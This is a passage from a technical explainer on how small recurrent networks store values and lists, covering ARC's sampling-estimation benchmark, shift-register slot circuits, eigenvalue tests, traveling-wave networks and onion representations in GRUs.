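The right-hand sides use the values from before x arrives. Unit a lags one step behind, so at that point it is the maximum without the previous number. By the same identity as before, c′ is the maximum of all the numbers except the previous one, minus x. Unit d does the same with no number left out. For e, the difference c − d replaces the full maximum in a + b with the maximum that c computed one step earlier, so e′ leaves out the number from two steps back.

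After the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the values are c = 0.2, d = 0.9 and e = 0.9. Adding back the last input, 0.3, gives 0.5, 1.2 and 1.2. The maximum stays at 1.2 when the first number is left out but drops to 0.5 when the previous number is left out, so the previous number was the largest and 0.5 is the second-largest.

These maxima do not determine the position of the second-largest number, so the hidden state must also encode some information about where that number was. For example, the sequences 0.3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 have the same three leave-one-out maxima, but the second-largest number is in position 3 in the first sequence and position 1 in the second.

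ARC extended the construction by hand to a 22-unit network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. The zero floor in the running maximum may account for much of the remaining error. The second-largest of ten Gaussian numbers is negative with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, and the maxima then no longer contain its value. The handcrafted network has six more units than the trained one, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to its own, so the trained network may use this method only in part.

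The other 11 units of the trained network have denser connections, so they are hard to isolate in the same way. The rounding errors, which ARC's derivation leaves out, also matter more as one unit builds on another. For these reasons, ARC has no good mechanistic estimate of the 95.3%.

### What readers have added

Several readers of ARC's post studied the network. One of them modeled the recurrent inputs to units 1, 6, 7 and 8, meaning what the rest of the hidden state will contribute to each unit at the next step. The model was a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest (or zero, if the second-largest is negative), with weights that depend on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. It fitted the inputs with an R² of 0.992, although the R² was around 0.95 for some subsets.

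For three of the four units, ARC's circuit already implies a formula of this kind. The recurrent input to c is the largest number excluding the latest one, which is the second-largest overall if the largest has just arrived and the largest otherwise. The input to e switches to the second-largest one step later, and the input to d is always the largest. The fit supports the circuit and extends it to unit 8. The fit does not cover the units outside this group, and the reader could not yet explain how the network keeps the position of the second-largest number.

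Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero. The network then answered every sequence correctly. Keane could also follow the hidden state as a product of matrices. Let the mask D(t) be the diagonal on/off matrix for step t, as in the exact search for fixed points. If the second of the two numbers arrives at step s, the final state is

h(n) = D(n) W D(n−1) W … D(s+1) W h(s)

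For a fixed sequence of masks, the matrix product is exact, unlike the sum over paths in the resolvent. The masks were fairly stable when the sizes of the two numbers changed, so one product describes many inputs with the same two positions.

The products depend on which number comes first. When the largest number comes first, the product's largest eigenvalue modulus is between 0.76 and 1.05, and three directions account for 94–98% of the variance of the outputs. When the second-largest comes first, the modulus is between 1.37 and 2.91, and a single direction accounts for 87–93%. In both cases, the hidden state moves along a similar spiral over time, and the readout converts the angle on the spiral into a position. Swapping the two numbers adds an offset about a quarter as large, which helps the network pick the correct position of the two. This is probably the best available account of how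 the network stores a position.

But it does not explain the accuracy. The network makes mistakes on 4.7% of ordinary sequences and on none of the reduced ones, so its mistakes depend on the eight numbers that Keane removed. Keane also found the masks and the spiral by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive them from the weights and then account for those eight numbers.

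### Progress on random networks

ARC has since made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks with random weights. Its method passes a description of the input distribution through the layers, starting with means and covariances and adding higher-order terms for more accuracy. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times lower, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

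The 432-parameter network differs from these in important ways. It has 16 units instead of 256, its ten steps act like ten layers, and all the layers share one trained matrix. Wu and colleagues list narrow, deep and trained networks as open problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several other problems, but those problems also involve random instances.

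In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest with the same kind of random network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the size as 1,024 units and 16 layers, with submissions open until 17 October. In its announcement, ARC calls the problem hard for trained networks "even for tiny models" and plans to start from random weights and adapt the estimate at each step of training. Starting there seems sensible, given Schuessler and colleagues' finding that training adapts the weight changes to the initial random matrix. But this approach requires a record of the training, which people trying to understand an existing network often do not have.

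ARC's challenge to match sampling on the 432-parameter network therefore still seems to be open. To prevent lucky guesses, ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to its weights to change the accuracy noticeably. A method that always returned 95.3% would fail this test.

### Is this the right standard?

ARC's standard is attractive mainly because an explanation can fail it. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* contrasts it with earlier aims such as "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks", which do not specify when the work is done. For the 432-parameter network, the formulas for five units are simple, the proof by induction is short, and the handcrafted network works well, but none of this predicts how often the trained network errs. Without a numerical target, researchers might well stop before predicting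 that error rate.

The same concern came up in an October 2026 debate about a much larger network, the language model GPT-2 XL. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire estimated that about 70% of 500 sampled units had one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture, since a unit with a clear meaning may do something else in combination with others.

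Surprise accounting is harder to defend as a precise measure, because the number of bits depends on what else one thinks the network could have been. In the logic circuit, the OR gate counts as 1 bit only because the count assumes that AND and OR were the only two options and equally likely. Nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation went into the ten-parameter network either, so a total of 36 bits would match that number about as plausibly as 40. ARC now concentrates on comparison with sampling, which does not have this problem.

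But sampling is a demanding baseline for a small network, because each run takes so little computation. Failing to beat 10,000 runs is little evidence of whether an analysis has found the right mechanism. The comparison makes more sense for events too rare to sample. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could detect with similar computation, with a relative error below 30%, though again only in random networks. ARC wants to use such estimates to predict rare failures of large AI systems. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director, Paul Christiano, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks every computational phenomenon very probably has a good explanation, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

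Meeting the standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing where a network keeps a value. An accurate estimate of the error rate need not identify any stored quantity, and ARC itself doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. The two-unit circuit, however, leads to predictions that do not depend on the overall accuracy. For example, silencing b should keep a near zero and make the running maximum disappear. Adding 0.5 to a while b is silent should instead make the network treat every later number as if it had already seen a maximum 0.5 higher.

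## How a list of items is stored in the recurrent matrix

A network that does the repeat task must keep all of a list's items in order. Eight items of eight bits each make 2⁶⁴ possible lists, so searching for a resting state for each list is impractical. Karuvally and colleagues proposed in 2023 that plain tanh networks divide the hidden state into subspaces, each holding one item, and move every item to the next subspace at each step. They named these subspaces variable memories (slots, for short). *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024) extended the tests and described the moving items as waves.

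### Three slots in a ring

Take a linear network with three slots that hold one number each. A new number enters slot 3, and the output is whatever slot 3 holds. At every step, slot 1 takes over the contents of slot 2, slot 2 those of slot 3, and slot 3 those of slot 1. The recurrent matrix therefore has the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). With the list 5, 2, 7, the network does the following:

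| Step | Input | Slots 1, 2, 3 | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0, 0, 5 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 2 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 5, 2, 7 | none |
| 4 | none | 2, 7, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | none | 7, 5, 2 | 2 |
| 6 | none | 5, 2, 7 | 7 |

Slot 1 stays empty until the third number arrives, so the link from slot 1 back to slot 3 does not disturb the inputs.

After three steps without input, every number is back where it started. So W³ = I, and every eigenvalue satisfies λ³ = 1. The solutions are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.866i, which all have modulus 1 and lie at angles of 0°, 120° and −120°. *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (2026) gives the eigenvalues of any matrix whose rows are cyclic shifts of one another as the discrete Fourier transform of its first row.

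The eigenvectors give another description of the same memory. The eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is (1, 1, 1), and it carries the mean of the three numbers, here 4.67, which never changes. The remainder, (0.33, −2.67, 2.33), rotates by 120° per step. Someone looking only at the eigenvectors would see a constant and a rotation, and might not notice the slots.

### The block shift matrix

With s items of d numbers each, every 1 in the small matrix becomes a d × d identity matrix I and every 0 a d × d block of zeros. Karuvally and colleagues also let the last row apply any linear rule, which gives the matrix Φ:

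| | from slot 1 | from slot 2 | from slot 3 | … | from slot s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to slot 1 | 0 | I | 0 | … | 0 |
| to slot 2 | 0 | 0 | I | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| to slot s − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | I |
| to slot s | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | … | F_s |

Slot 1 holds the oldest item and slot s the newest. Each new item is the sum of the stored items, each multiplied by its slot's matrix F. For repeat copy, F₁ = I and the other F matrices are zero, so the new item is a copy of the oldest one and the list repeats.

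For eight items of eight bits, Φ is a 64 × 64 matrix in which 64 entries are 1 and the rest are 0. Its eighth power is the identity, so its eigenvalues are the eighth roots of 1. They lie at multiples of 45° on the unit circle, and each occurs eight times.

Karuvally and colleagues prove that this arrangement can represent any system whose next state depends on its last s states, if the rule for computing the next state is allowed to be nonlinear. The proof is immediate because the slots hold those s states. But the claim that training produces weights of this form needs evidence.

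### How tanh keeps the bits clean

A linear ring preserves any error in its values forever, but a tanh ring can correct errors in the same way as the latch. If each of the three links has weight 2, each value settles at ±0.9575, and an error shrinks about sixfold per step. At zero, the Jacobian's three eigenvalues have the same angles as before, but their modulus is 2.

This ring can hold any of the eight possible lists of three bits. Only the two lists whose bits are all equal are fixed points. The other six form two cycles of three states, and a search for fixed points would miss them.

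With links of weight 1.01 instead, the units settle at about ±0.17, in the nearly linear part of tanh, and an error shrinks by only about 2% per step. A larger modulus at zero therefore means that the network protects its bits more strongly but that a linear description fits it less well. Karuvally and colleagues observed that networks with eigenvalues further outside the unit circle usually kept repeating correctly for longer, as expected if each step corrects errors more strongly.

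### Recovering the slots

In a trained network, each slot is a set of directions that mix many units, so W has no visible blocks. But the readout weights V show where slot s is, and W shows where its contents go next. The method of Karuvally and colleagues follows from this:

1. Linearise the network at a fixed point. Without biases this can be the zero state, where the Jacobian equals W.
2. Compute the pseudo-inverse V⁺ of the readout matrix. Its columns are the smallest hidden states that produce a 1 on one output and zeros on the others, and they serve as the first estimate of slot s.
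3. Multiply by W once to get slot s − 1, twice to get slot s − 2, and so on: Ψₖ = Wˢ⁻ᵏ V⁺.
4. Remove from each estimate the part that fades, which lies along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have modulus below 1.
5. Put the estimates for all slots side by side in a matrix Ψ and compute Ψ⁺ W Ψ. If the network uses the shift circuit, the result should look like Φ.
6. Subtract from recorded hidden states whatever lies in the slots, find the principal components of the rest, and check how strongly those directions interact with the slots.

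A shift can be hard to see in the entries of W. For example, suppose a linear network has three units with no connections between them. Its recurrent matrix has 1, −1 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its input weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0), and its readout weights are (1, −1, 1). If it receives 3 and then 7, its state becomes (1.5, −1.5, 0) and then (5, −2, 0). Without further input, its state alternates between (5, 2, 0) and (5, −2, 0), and its output repeats 3, 7. No unit holds either number. Unit 1 holds half their sum, and unit 2 holds half their difference with alternating sign.

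Here V⁺ is (0.333, −0.333, 0.333), and multiplying it by W gives (0.333, 0.333, 0.167). The decaying direction is unit 3, so step 4 sets the last entry of both vectors to zero. W turns each of the resulting vectors into the other, so in this basis the recurrent matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is a ring of two slots. Rescaling both vectors so that the readout returns 1 from slot 2 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for slot 1 and (0.5, −0.5, 0) for slot 2. In these coordinates, the state (5, −2, 0) is 3 in slot 1 and 7 in slot 2.

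Step 4 needs care in non-normal networks. The 2024 paper subtracts an orthogonal projection onto the decaying eigenvectors, which works in the example because the eigenvectors are at right angles. For the earlier Jacobian with rows (1, 5) and (0, 0.5), the vector (0, 1) ends up at (10, 0), but the orthogonal projection leaves about (0.10, 0.99), which is nearly perpendicular to the lasting direction. A safer method keeps only the sum of r (l · v) over the modes that do not decay, where v is the estimate and r and l are each mode's right and left eigenvectors.

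The two papers also differ in step 3. The 2024 version multiplies V⁺ k times by the transpose of W. For repeat copy with an orthogonal W, both versions give the same slots. In general, multiplying by W gives the directions in which the contents lie, while multiplying by its transpose gives the directions used to read them for later outputs. These two sets of directions can differ for the same reason that right and left eigenvectors can.

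In 128-unit networks trained on repeat copy with eight items of eight bits, the transformed weights match the predicted pattern, in which each of slots 1 to 7 copies from the next and slot 8 copies from slot 1. Hidden states that had no visible pattern before the transformation show bits moving from slot to slot after it. On a second task, the last row of the transformed weights contains the combination of earlier items that the task requires. Some dimensions are missing from the slots in this task because the network drops bits once the rule no longer uses them.

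The method can fail when the rule acts before all the slots are full. Suppose there are two slots and each new item is the sum of the last two, as in the Fibonacci series. Multiplying slot 2 by W then gives slot 1 plus slot 2 instead of slot 1 alone. Repeat copy avoids this because its rule uses only slot 1, which stays empty until the last input. Karuvally and colleagues also found that in some networks the eigenvalues matched the theory but the method did not recover the slots clearly. They attribute this to small errors in the pseudo-inverse.

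### The test on four tasks

To test the theory without recovering the slots, Karuvally and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of trained networks with those of Φ. A change of basis doesn't alter eigenvalues, so the two sets should match if a network uses the circuit, however it mixes its units. They trained networks with 64 or 128 units on repeat copy and three tasks with other linear rules, using 20 random seeds. For each setting, they linearised the trained networks and measured the average error in the eigenvalues' angles. The table gives this error for networks without biases, with the test accuracy in brackets. The penalty is the strength of L2 regularisation, which keeps weights small.

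| Setting | Repeat copy | Second task | Third task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, no penalty | undefined (0.97) | 0.0075 (1.00) | 0.0026 (1.00) | 0.0112 (0.94) |
| 64 units, penalty 0.001 | undefined (0.88) | undefined (0.85) | 0.0010 (0.97) | 0.0011 (1.00) |
| 128 units, no penalty | 0.0005 (1.00) | 0.0055 (0.98) | 0.0031 (0.98) | 0.0022 (1.00) |
| 128 units, penalty 0.001 | undefined (0.93) | 0.0031 (0.98) | 0.0005 (1.00) | 0.0006 (1.00) |

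The error is undefined when the trained matrix and Φ have different ranks. Rank here presumably means the number of eigenvalues that do not decay, because a trained 128 × 128 matrix would almost always have full rank in the usual sense.

For networks with biases, the error was defined in the same 12 of 16 settings, and the largest error was 0.0152. If the angles are in radians, that is less than 1°, whereas neighbouring groups of eigenvalues in repeat copy are 45° apart. The 2023 preprint also tried a penalty of 0.1. Accuracy then fell to 0.50 on every task, which is no better than guessing each bit, and no match was defined.

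When the trained networks can be compared with the theory, they agree very closely. But on repeat copy, the task that illustrates the theory, they match in only one of the four settings. The weight penalty may prevent the match by pulling eigenvalues inside the unit circle, where memories fade. With 64 units and no penalty, the networks don't match because the circuit needs all 64 dimensions, and they found a compressed solution with 97% accuracy instead.

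A network trained on 16 items of 5 bits showed similar compression. Its eigenvalues formed 16 evenly spaced groups, as predicted, but with three or four in each group instead of five. Only 63 eigenvalues lay near the unit circle, although the list contains 80 bits.

A linear network could not do this without errors. Its outputs over one full repetition would be an 80 × 80 matrix times the stored bits. For every output to have the right sign for every list, each diagonal entry would have to exceed the combined size of the other entries in its row, and any such matrix has rank 80. The trained network must therefore either use the nonlinearity of tanh or get some lists wrong. Karuvally and colleagues conclude that it uses a nonlinear code, and its slots remained hard to read even in the new basis.

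### What matching eigenvalues prove

The test ignores the eigenvalues' moduli because tanh limits how far activity can grow. This is reasonable for eigenvalues on or outside the unit circle, but activity decays when the modulus is below 1. If every link in the three-slot tanh ring has weight 0.9, for example, the angles are exactly right and the list still fades. Counting only eigenvalues with modulus at least 1 excludes this case, but it does not distinguish a ring with weight 1.01 from one with weight 2, which corrects errors far more strongly.

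Eigenvalues also give no information about the input or the readout. Changing the readout of the three-slot ring to (1, 1, 1) would make the network output the sum of the list at every step without changing its eigenvalues. When eigenvalues are repeated, matrices that share them can differ even more. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has the same eigenvalues as the identity matrix, but it adds the second number to the first at every step.

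Trained networks are sensitive to such differences. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) trained tanh networks without biases on the same task of eight 8-bit items and scored the first 128 items they produced after the input. Dräger then used a Schur decomposition to write W in an orthogonal basis where it is block triangular. The diagonal blocks contain the eigenvalues, and the entries above them, the non-normal couplings, connect one direction to another. Setting these couplings to zero leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

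One 72-unit network, whose training started from an orthogonal matrix, had 64 leading eigenvalues, exactly as many as the circuit needs. Removing different couplings from it had very different effects:

| Couplings removed | Share of bits correct |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| among the other 8 directions | 1.00 |
| among the 64 leading directions | 0.88 |
| from the other directions into the leading ones | 0.64 |
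| all three | 0.62 |

So two matrices can have identical eigenvalues while one repeats the list perfectly and the other does little better than guessing.

The largest drop may occur because part of each input reaches the slots through directions that fade. In the earlier matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 0.5), replacing the 5 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues at 1 and 0.5, but an input to unit 2 no longer affects unit 1.

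Dräger constrained a second network to have a normal recurrent matrix. This network had 68 leading eigenvalues, and removing its few remaining couplings changed nothing. The copy results come from these two networks only. Dräger also cautions that removing a coupling may be harmless only because activity during the task doesn't lie along the directions involved.

The eigenvalue test is therefore better at ruling out the circuit than at confirming it. A clear mismatch in a network that solves the task would count against the theory. The transformed weights are stronger evidence for the circuit because they also show where the readout and the task's rule fit into it.

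Both kinds of evidence come from tasks with binary items and linear rules, a limit that Karuvally and colleagues acknowledge. Φ is also linear, so it should do best on these tasks. Even so, the theory does not always describe the input phase. On the third task, temporary activity obscured the slots during the first three steps, although the hidden state followed the theory by step 16.

### Moving items or fixed registers

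A plain recurrent network has the same readout weights at every step, so it can read the same place each time if the stored items move. In an older view of working memory, each item stays in a fixed register until the network uses or overwrites it, so the network also needs a signal that selects which register to output.

A decoder trained to identify an item from the hidden state at one step can distinguish the two arrangements, because it should keep working at later steps if the item stays in place and fail if the item moves. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) ran this test in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, using plain and gated networks that were shown six pictures in a row. The networks had to indicate whether each picture matched the location, category or identity of the one shown one, two or three steps earlier.

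Decoders trained when a picture appeared did poorly at later steps, which is evidence against fixed registers. But the same decoders worked on other pictures when those pictures appeared, so all pictures entered through the same subspace. In networks trained on several features, the code for a picture partly returned to its original form when that picture was needed. This resembles the ring, where an item returns to its entry slot when it is due for output.

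Lei and colleagues then fitted rotations that carry the decoders from one step to the next. A rotation fitted for one picture also worked for another picture of the same age, but not at the next age. This failure would probably occur even in a perfect shift circuit, which applies the same matrix at every step, because a rotation fitted to the directions in one slot is hardly constrained in the others.

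Some trained networks do store items in fixed slots. In *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025) trained standard networks to recall sequences in order and found two kinds of solution. Some networks kept each item in a fixed subspace, and others used subspaces that changed over time. The networks with fixed slots could handle sequence lengths not seen in training, while the others put items in the wrong order.

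A ring of fixed size would also have trouble with new lengths. If the three-slot ring receives only two numbers, slot 1 is still empty when the output should begin, so the first output is 0 and the list starts one step late. It is unclear whether this caused the errors in Wang and colleagues' networks, but their result shows that the shift circuit is not the only way to store a list, even in networks with standard architectures and training.

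A network can store items in slots and still move them from one slot to another. In *A tale of two algorithms*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues describe working memory as a set of structured subspaces, or activity slots, that the network can control. The shift circuit would be a simple case in which the only operation is to move every item to the next slot.

### Networks with the shift built in

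Gradient descent has to form the ring, but early in the training of Karuvally and colleagues' networks, the gradient shrank exponentially with the age of the input. This decay nearly disappeared once the largest eigenvalue modulus had passed 1. Initializing the recurrent matrix as a shift avoids that phase.

Keller, Welling and colleagues built such a network in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023). Its ReLU units form several rings, each unit receives input only from nearby positions, and the weights are the same all the way round. The weights start as an exact shift, which training can change. The comparison network starts from the identity matrix, so each value initially stays in its own unit.

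Both networks had to copy ten symbols after a delay. The identity network, with 625 units, lost much of its accuracy once the delay exceeded ten steps, whereas a wave network with 600 units still copied perfectly after 480. Much of this advantage comes from the starting weights. When Keller and colleagues left the shift out of the wave network's starting weights, its error at delays beyond ten steps rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Adding a shift to the identity network's starting weights reduced its error by a factor of 50 to 30,000, depending on the delay.

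On images of digits presented one pixel at a time, the wave network was slightly less accurate than the identity network (97.6% against 98.5%). When the pixels were presented in a fixed scrambled order, the wave network was more accurate (96.7% against 92.5%). Wave networks that started from random weights also developed waves during training. However, their local connections with shared weights already make waves easy to learn, so this is weaker evidence that training favours waves than the results from unrestricted networks.

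Evenly spaced eigenvalue angles help in linear models too. In *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), models learned long delays of up to 2,000 steps better when their angles started evenly spaced than when they started random.

Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, went further and fixed the recurrent matrix as a shift. They trained only the input weights, biases and readout. Their shift is an open chain instead of a ring, so inputs enter at one end and the other end does not feed back into it. This network copied ten symbols after delays of 100 and 250 steps. A plain network of the same size diverged, and one with an orthogonal recurrent matrix came close to solving the task at 100 steps but then lost the solution.

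A chain of units like this has only zero eigenvalues, so Dobson and Ragni instead compute the stable rank of the matrix of derivatives of the current hidden state with respect to all past inputs. The stable rank is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it estimates how many independent input directions still affect the state. Among untrained networks, the chain's stable rank kept growing with every step, while that of the plain and orthogonal networks levelled off well below their number of units.

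The chain needs many units because it stores the blank steps as well as the symbols. At eight units per step, a delay of 100 takes 960 units and a delay of 250 takes 2,160. A ring of ten slots could hold the same ten symbols in far fewer units, but the network would need another mechanism to keep its output blank while the symbols went round.

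## How gated networks store a list

The shift circuit keeps a list by moving every item at every step. A gated network controls how much of each unit's old value it overwrites, so it can instead write an item once and leave it in place.

### The two common gated units

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes two gates and a candidate value for every unit, then mixes the candidate with the old state. In the notation used for the plain network:

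z(t) = σ(W_z h(t−1) + U_z x(t) + b_z)

r(t) = σ(W_r h(t−1) + U_r x(t) + b_r)

u(t) = tanh(W (r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + U x(t) + b)

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ u(t)

Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which lies between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The update gate z determines what share of the old value the candidate u replaces. The reset gate r determines how much of the old state the candidate takes into account. If both gates are 1 everywhere, the GRU is a plain tanh network. (Some software, including PyTorch, swaps the roles of z and 1 − z, which is worth checking before calling a gate open or closed.)

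The long short-term memory (LSTM) cell carries two vectors, c and h:

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o work like z, each with its own weights, and g is the candidate. Because f and i are separate, an LSTM can keep an old value in full and add to it, so an entry of c can count upwards. The entries of a GRU's state stay between −1 and 1 if they start from zero. The output gate can set h to nearly zero while c keeps its value, so recording h alone may miss the memory.

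Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs to study the repeat task because a GRU has only one vector to intervene on. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) also analysed LSTMs in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, joining h and c into a single vector.

### A closed gate as a latch

When a unit's update gate z is 0, the unit keeps its value whatever the input. At z = 0.01, the unit replaces 1% of its value with the candidate value at each step, so if the candidate is 0, the value decays with a time constant of 99.5 steps.

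The tanh latch protects a bit by pulling the state back after a disturbance. A frozen unit instead keeps inputs out. It can hold any number, but nothing corrects an error in it. Freezing the unit also avoids much of the training problem that Bengio and colleagues described. With z = 0.01 and a fixed candidate, a small change in the state is still 61% of its original size after 50 steps, whereas in the tanh latch hardly any of it is left after ten.

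A GRU can combine both kinds of protection. Take one unit with r = 1 and

z = σ(10p − 5), u = tanh(2h + 6s)

where p is 1 during a pulse and 0 otherwise, and s is the sign of the pulse (0 if there is none). Between pulses, z is 0.0067. The resting states are still ±0.9575, because for any z above 0 the update leaves h unchanged exactly when h = u. A positive pulse opens the gate to 0.993 and takes the unit from −0.9575 to 0.986 in one step. A one-step disturbance of size 1 to the candidate, which would move the plain latch from −0.9575 to −0.724, moves this unit by only 0.0016. But errors now fade slowly, with a decay time of about 179 steps instead of 0.56.

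The gate thus plays the role of Δt/τ in a continuous-time network. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) says that it controls each unit's effective time constant. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) finds that slow directions accumulate as update gates become more switch-like. Line attractors can then appear over a wide range of parameters, without the fine tuning that plain networks usually need. Gates therefore make continuous values easy to store. When the memory is a list of symbols, its discreteness may have to come from what the network writes to memory and how it reads the contents back.

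### Testing for one subspace per symbol

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to repeat lists of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30, with five runs per size. During the repeat phase, each network received its previous output as input. Networks with 128 or more units repeated almost every test list correctly. Those with 64 units repeated 97% correctly, and those with 48 units repeated 95%.

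The first hypothesis was that each position in the list has its own linear subspace of the final hidden state, a set of directions that holds only the symbol at that position. Csordás and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, in which they ran the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copied part of the source's hidden state into the base's. If the copied part holds the symbols at positions 1 and 3, the network should output the base list with the source's symbols in those two positions.

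The right part to copy is rarely a set of individual units. In the earlier two-slot linear example, the list 3, 7 gave the state (5, −2, 0), where slot 1 is the sum of the first two entries and slot 2 is their difference. The list 4, 1 gives (2.5, 1.5, 0). Copying only unit 1 from the second state into the first gives (2.5, −2, 0), which decodes as 0.5, 4.5, a useless mix of the two lists. Copying slot 1 gives (5.5, −1.5, 0), which decodes correctly as 4, 7.

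Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds such directions by gradient descent:

1. Freeze the network's weights and choose a rotation matrix R to train.
2. Compute R h for the base and the source.
3. Copy the coordinates assigned to the chosen variable from the source into the base.
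4. Rotate back with Rᵀ, let the network continue from there, and compare its output with what the hypothesis predicts.
5. Adjust R to reduce the difference, then measure the success rate on new inputs.

In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number with a mask. Csordás and colleagues likewise used training to assign each coordinate to one position or to none. Every list has a first symbol, but few have a ninth, so a network might well give the first more coordinates.

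| Units | Lists repeated correctly | One subspace per symbol | One subspace per pair | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last three columns give the success rates of interventions based on three hypotheses. The first hypothesis holds only for the two largest sizes.

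### Pairs of symbols

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols. This would suit a network that receives its own output, because it could look up the pair that begins with the symbol it has just produced and output the other half. The lookup is ambiguous when a symbol occurs more than once, as happens in about 74% of random nine-symbol lists, so the network would also need a way to tell the occurrences apart.

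To change one symbol under this hypothesis, the intervention has to replace two pairs, and the neighbouring symbols in the source must match those in the base. It works almost perfectly with 256 units and about half the time with 128. (It also works whenever the single-symbol version does, so the high values for the largest networks do not show that they store pairs.)

At 48 and 64 units, both hypotheses fail almost completely. To test whether the search can find subspaces in such small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that received only blank inputs during the repeat phase. At 64 units, the pair intervention then succeeded 95% of the time. The search can therefore work at that size, so the ordinary 64-unit networks must store the list in some other way.

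### Storing position as size

In a 1,024-unit network, the update gates start open and then close sharply, at different positions for different groups of units. Once a group's gates close, its state stops changing and it keeps the symbol for that position. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together.

Gradual closing gives each symbol a different size in the final state. If the candidate depends only on the current symbol and all units share the same gate values, the share of symbol k after L steps is

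z(k) (1 − z(k+1)) … (1 − z(L))

Gates of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 give shares of about 0.81, 0.089 and 0.009, so each symbol's share is roughly a tenth of the one before. With a constant gate of 0.5, the shares instead double with each symbol, from 0.125 to 0.25 to 0.5.

This led to the third hypothesis, that a symbol has the same direction at every position and its size encodes the position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list a, b, a becomes

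1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To read the list, the network outputs the symbol with the largest entry and subtracts that symbol at the current scale:

| State | Larger entry | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0.1) | first | a | 1·a |
| (0.01, 0.1) | second | b | 0.1·b |
| (0.01, 0) | first | a | 0.01·a |

Adding 0.1(a − b) = (0.1, −0.1) to the state changes only the second item, from b to a. The state becomes (1.11, 0), which decodes as a, a, a.

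Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network that works this way, with each scale 0.4 times the one before. When the repeat phase starts, the scale switches to −1 and shrinks again at the same rate, so the operation that added each symbol now subtracts it when the output is fed back as input. All five trained copies were perfect on the validation lists. The ratio must be below 0.5 to guarantee that later symbols together cannot outweigh an earlier one. At 0.4, their scales add up to at most 0.67 times the earlier symbol's scale. At 0.6, the list a, b, b, b gives totals of 1 for a and 1.176 for b, so the first output is wrong.

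For the trained GRUs, they fitted the intervention

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b

E holds one vector per symbol, trained separately from the network's input vectors. The scale s(j) depends on the position j, and each unit has its own g, γ, β and b. The success rate was 83% with 48 units and 87% with 64. It was 21% when γ and β were both fixed at 1, which removes exponential decay.

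The gates explain how the network writes the layers, but the study does not trace how the trained weights subtract them. The network must also track the current scale, which the toy model stores as a separate number. Csordás and colleagues found the code by watching gate values while the network ran, so it is still unclear how to recognise the code from the weights alone.

### Why the small networks use it

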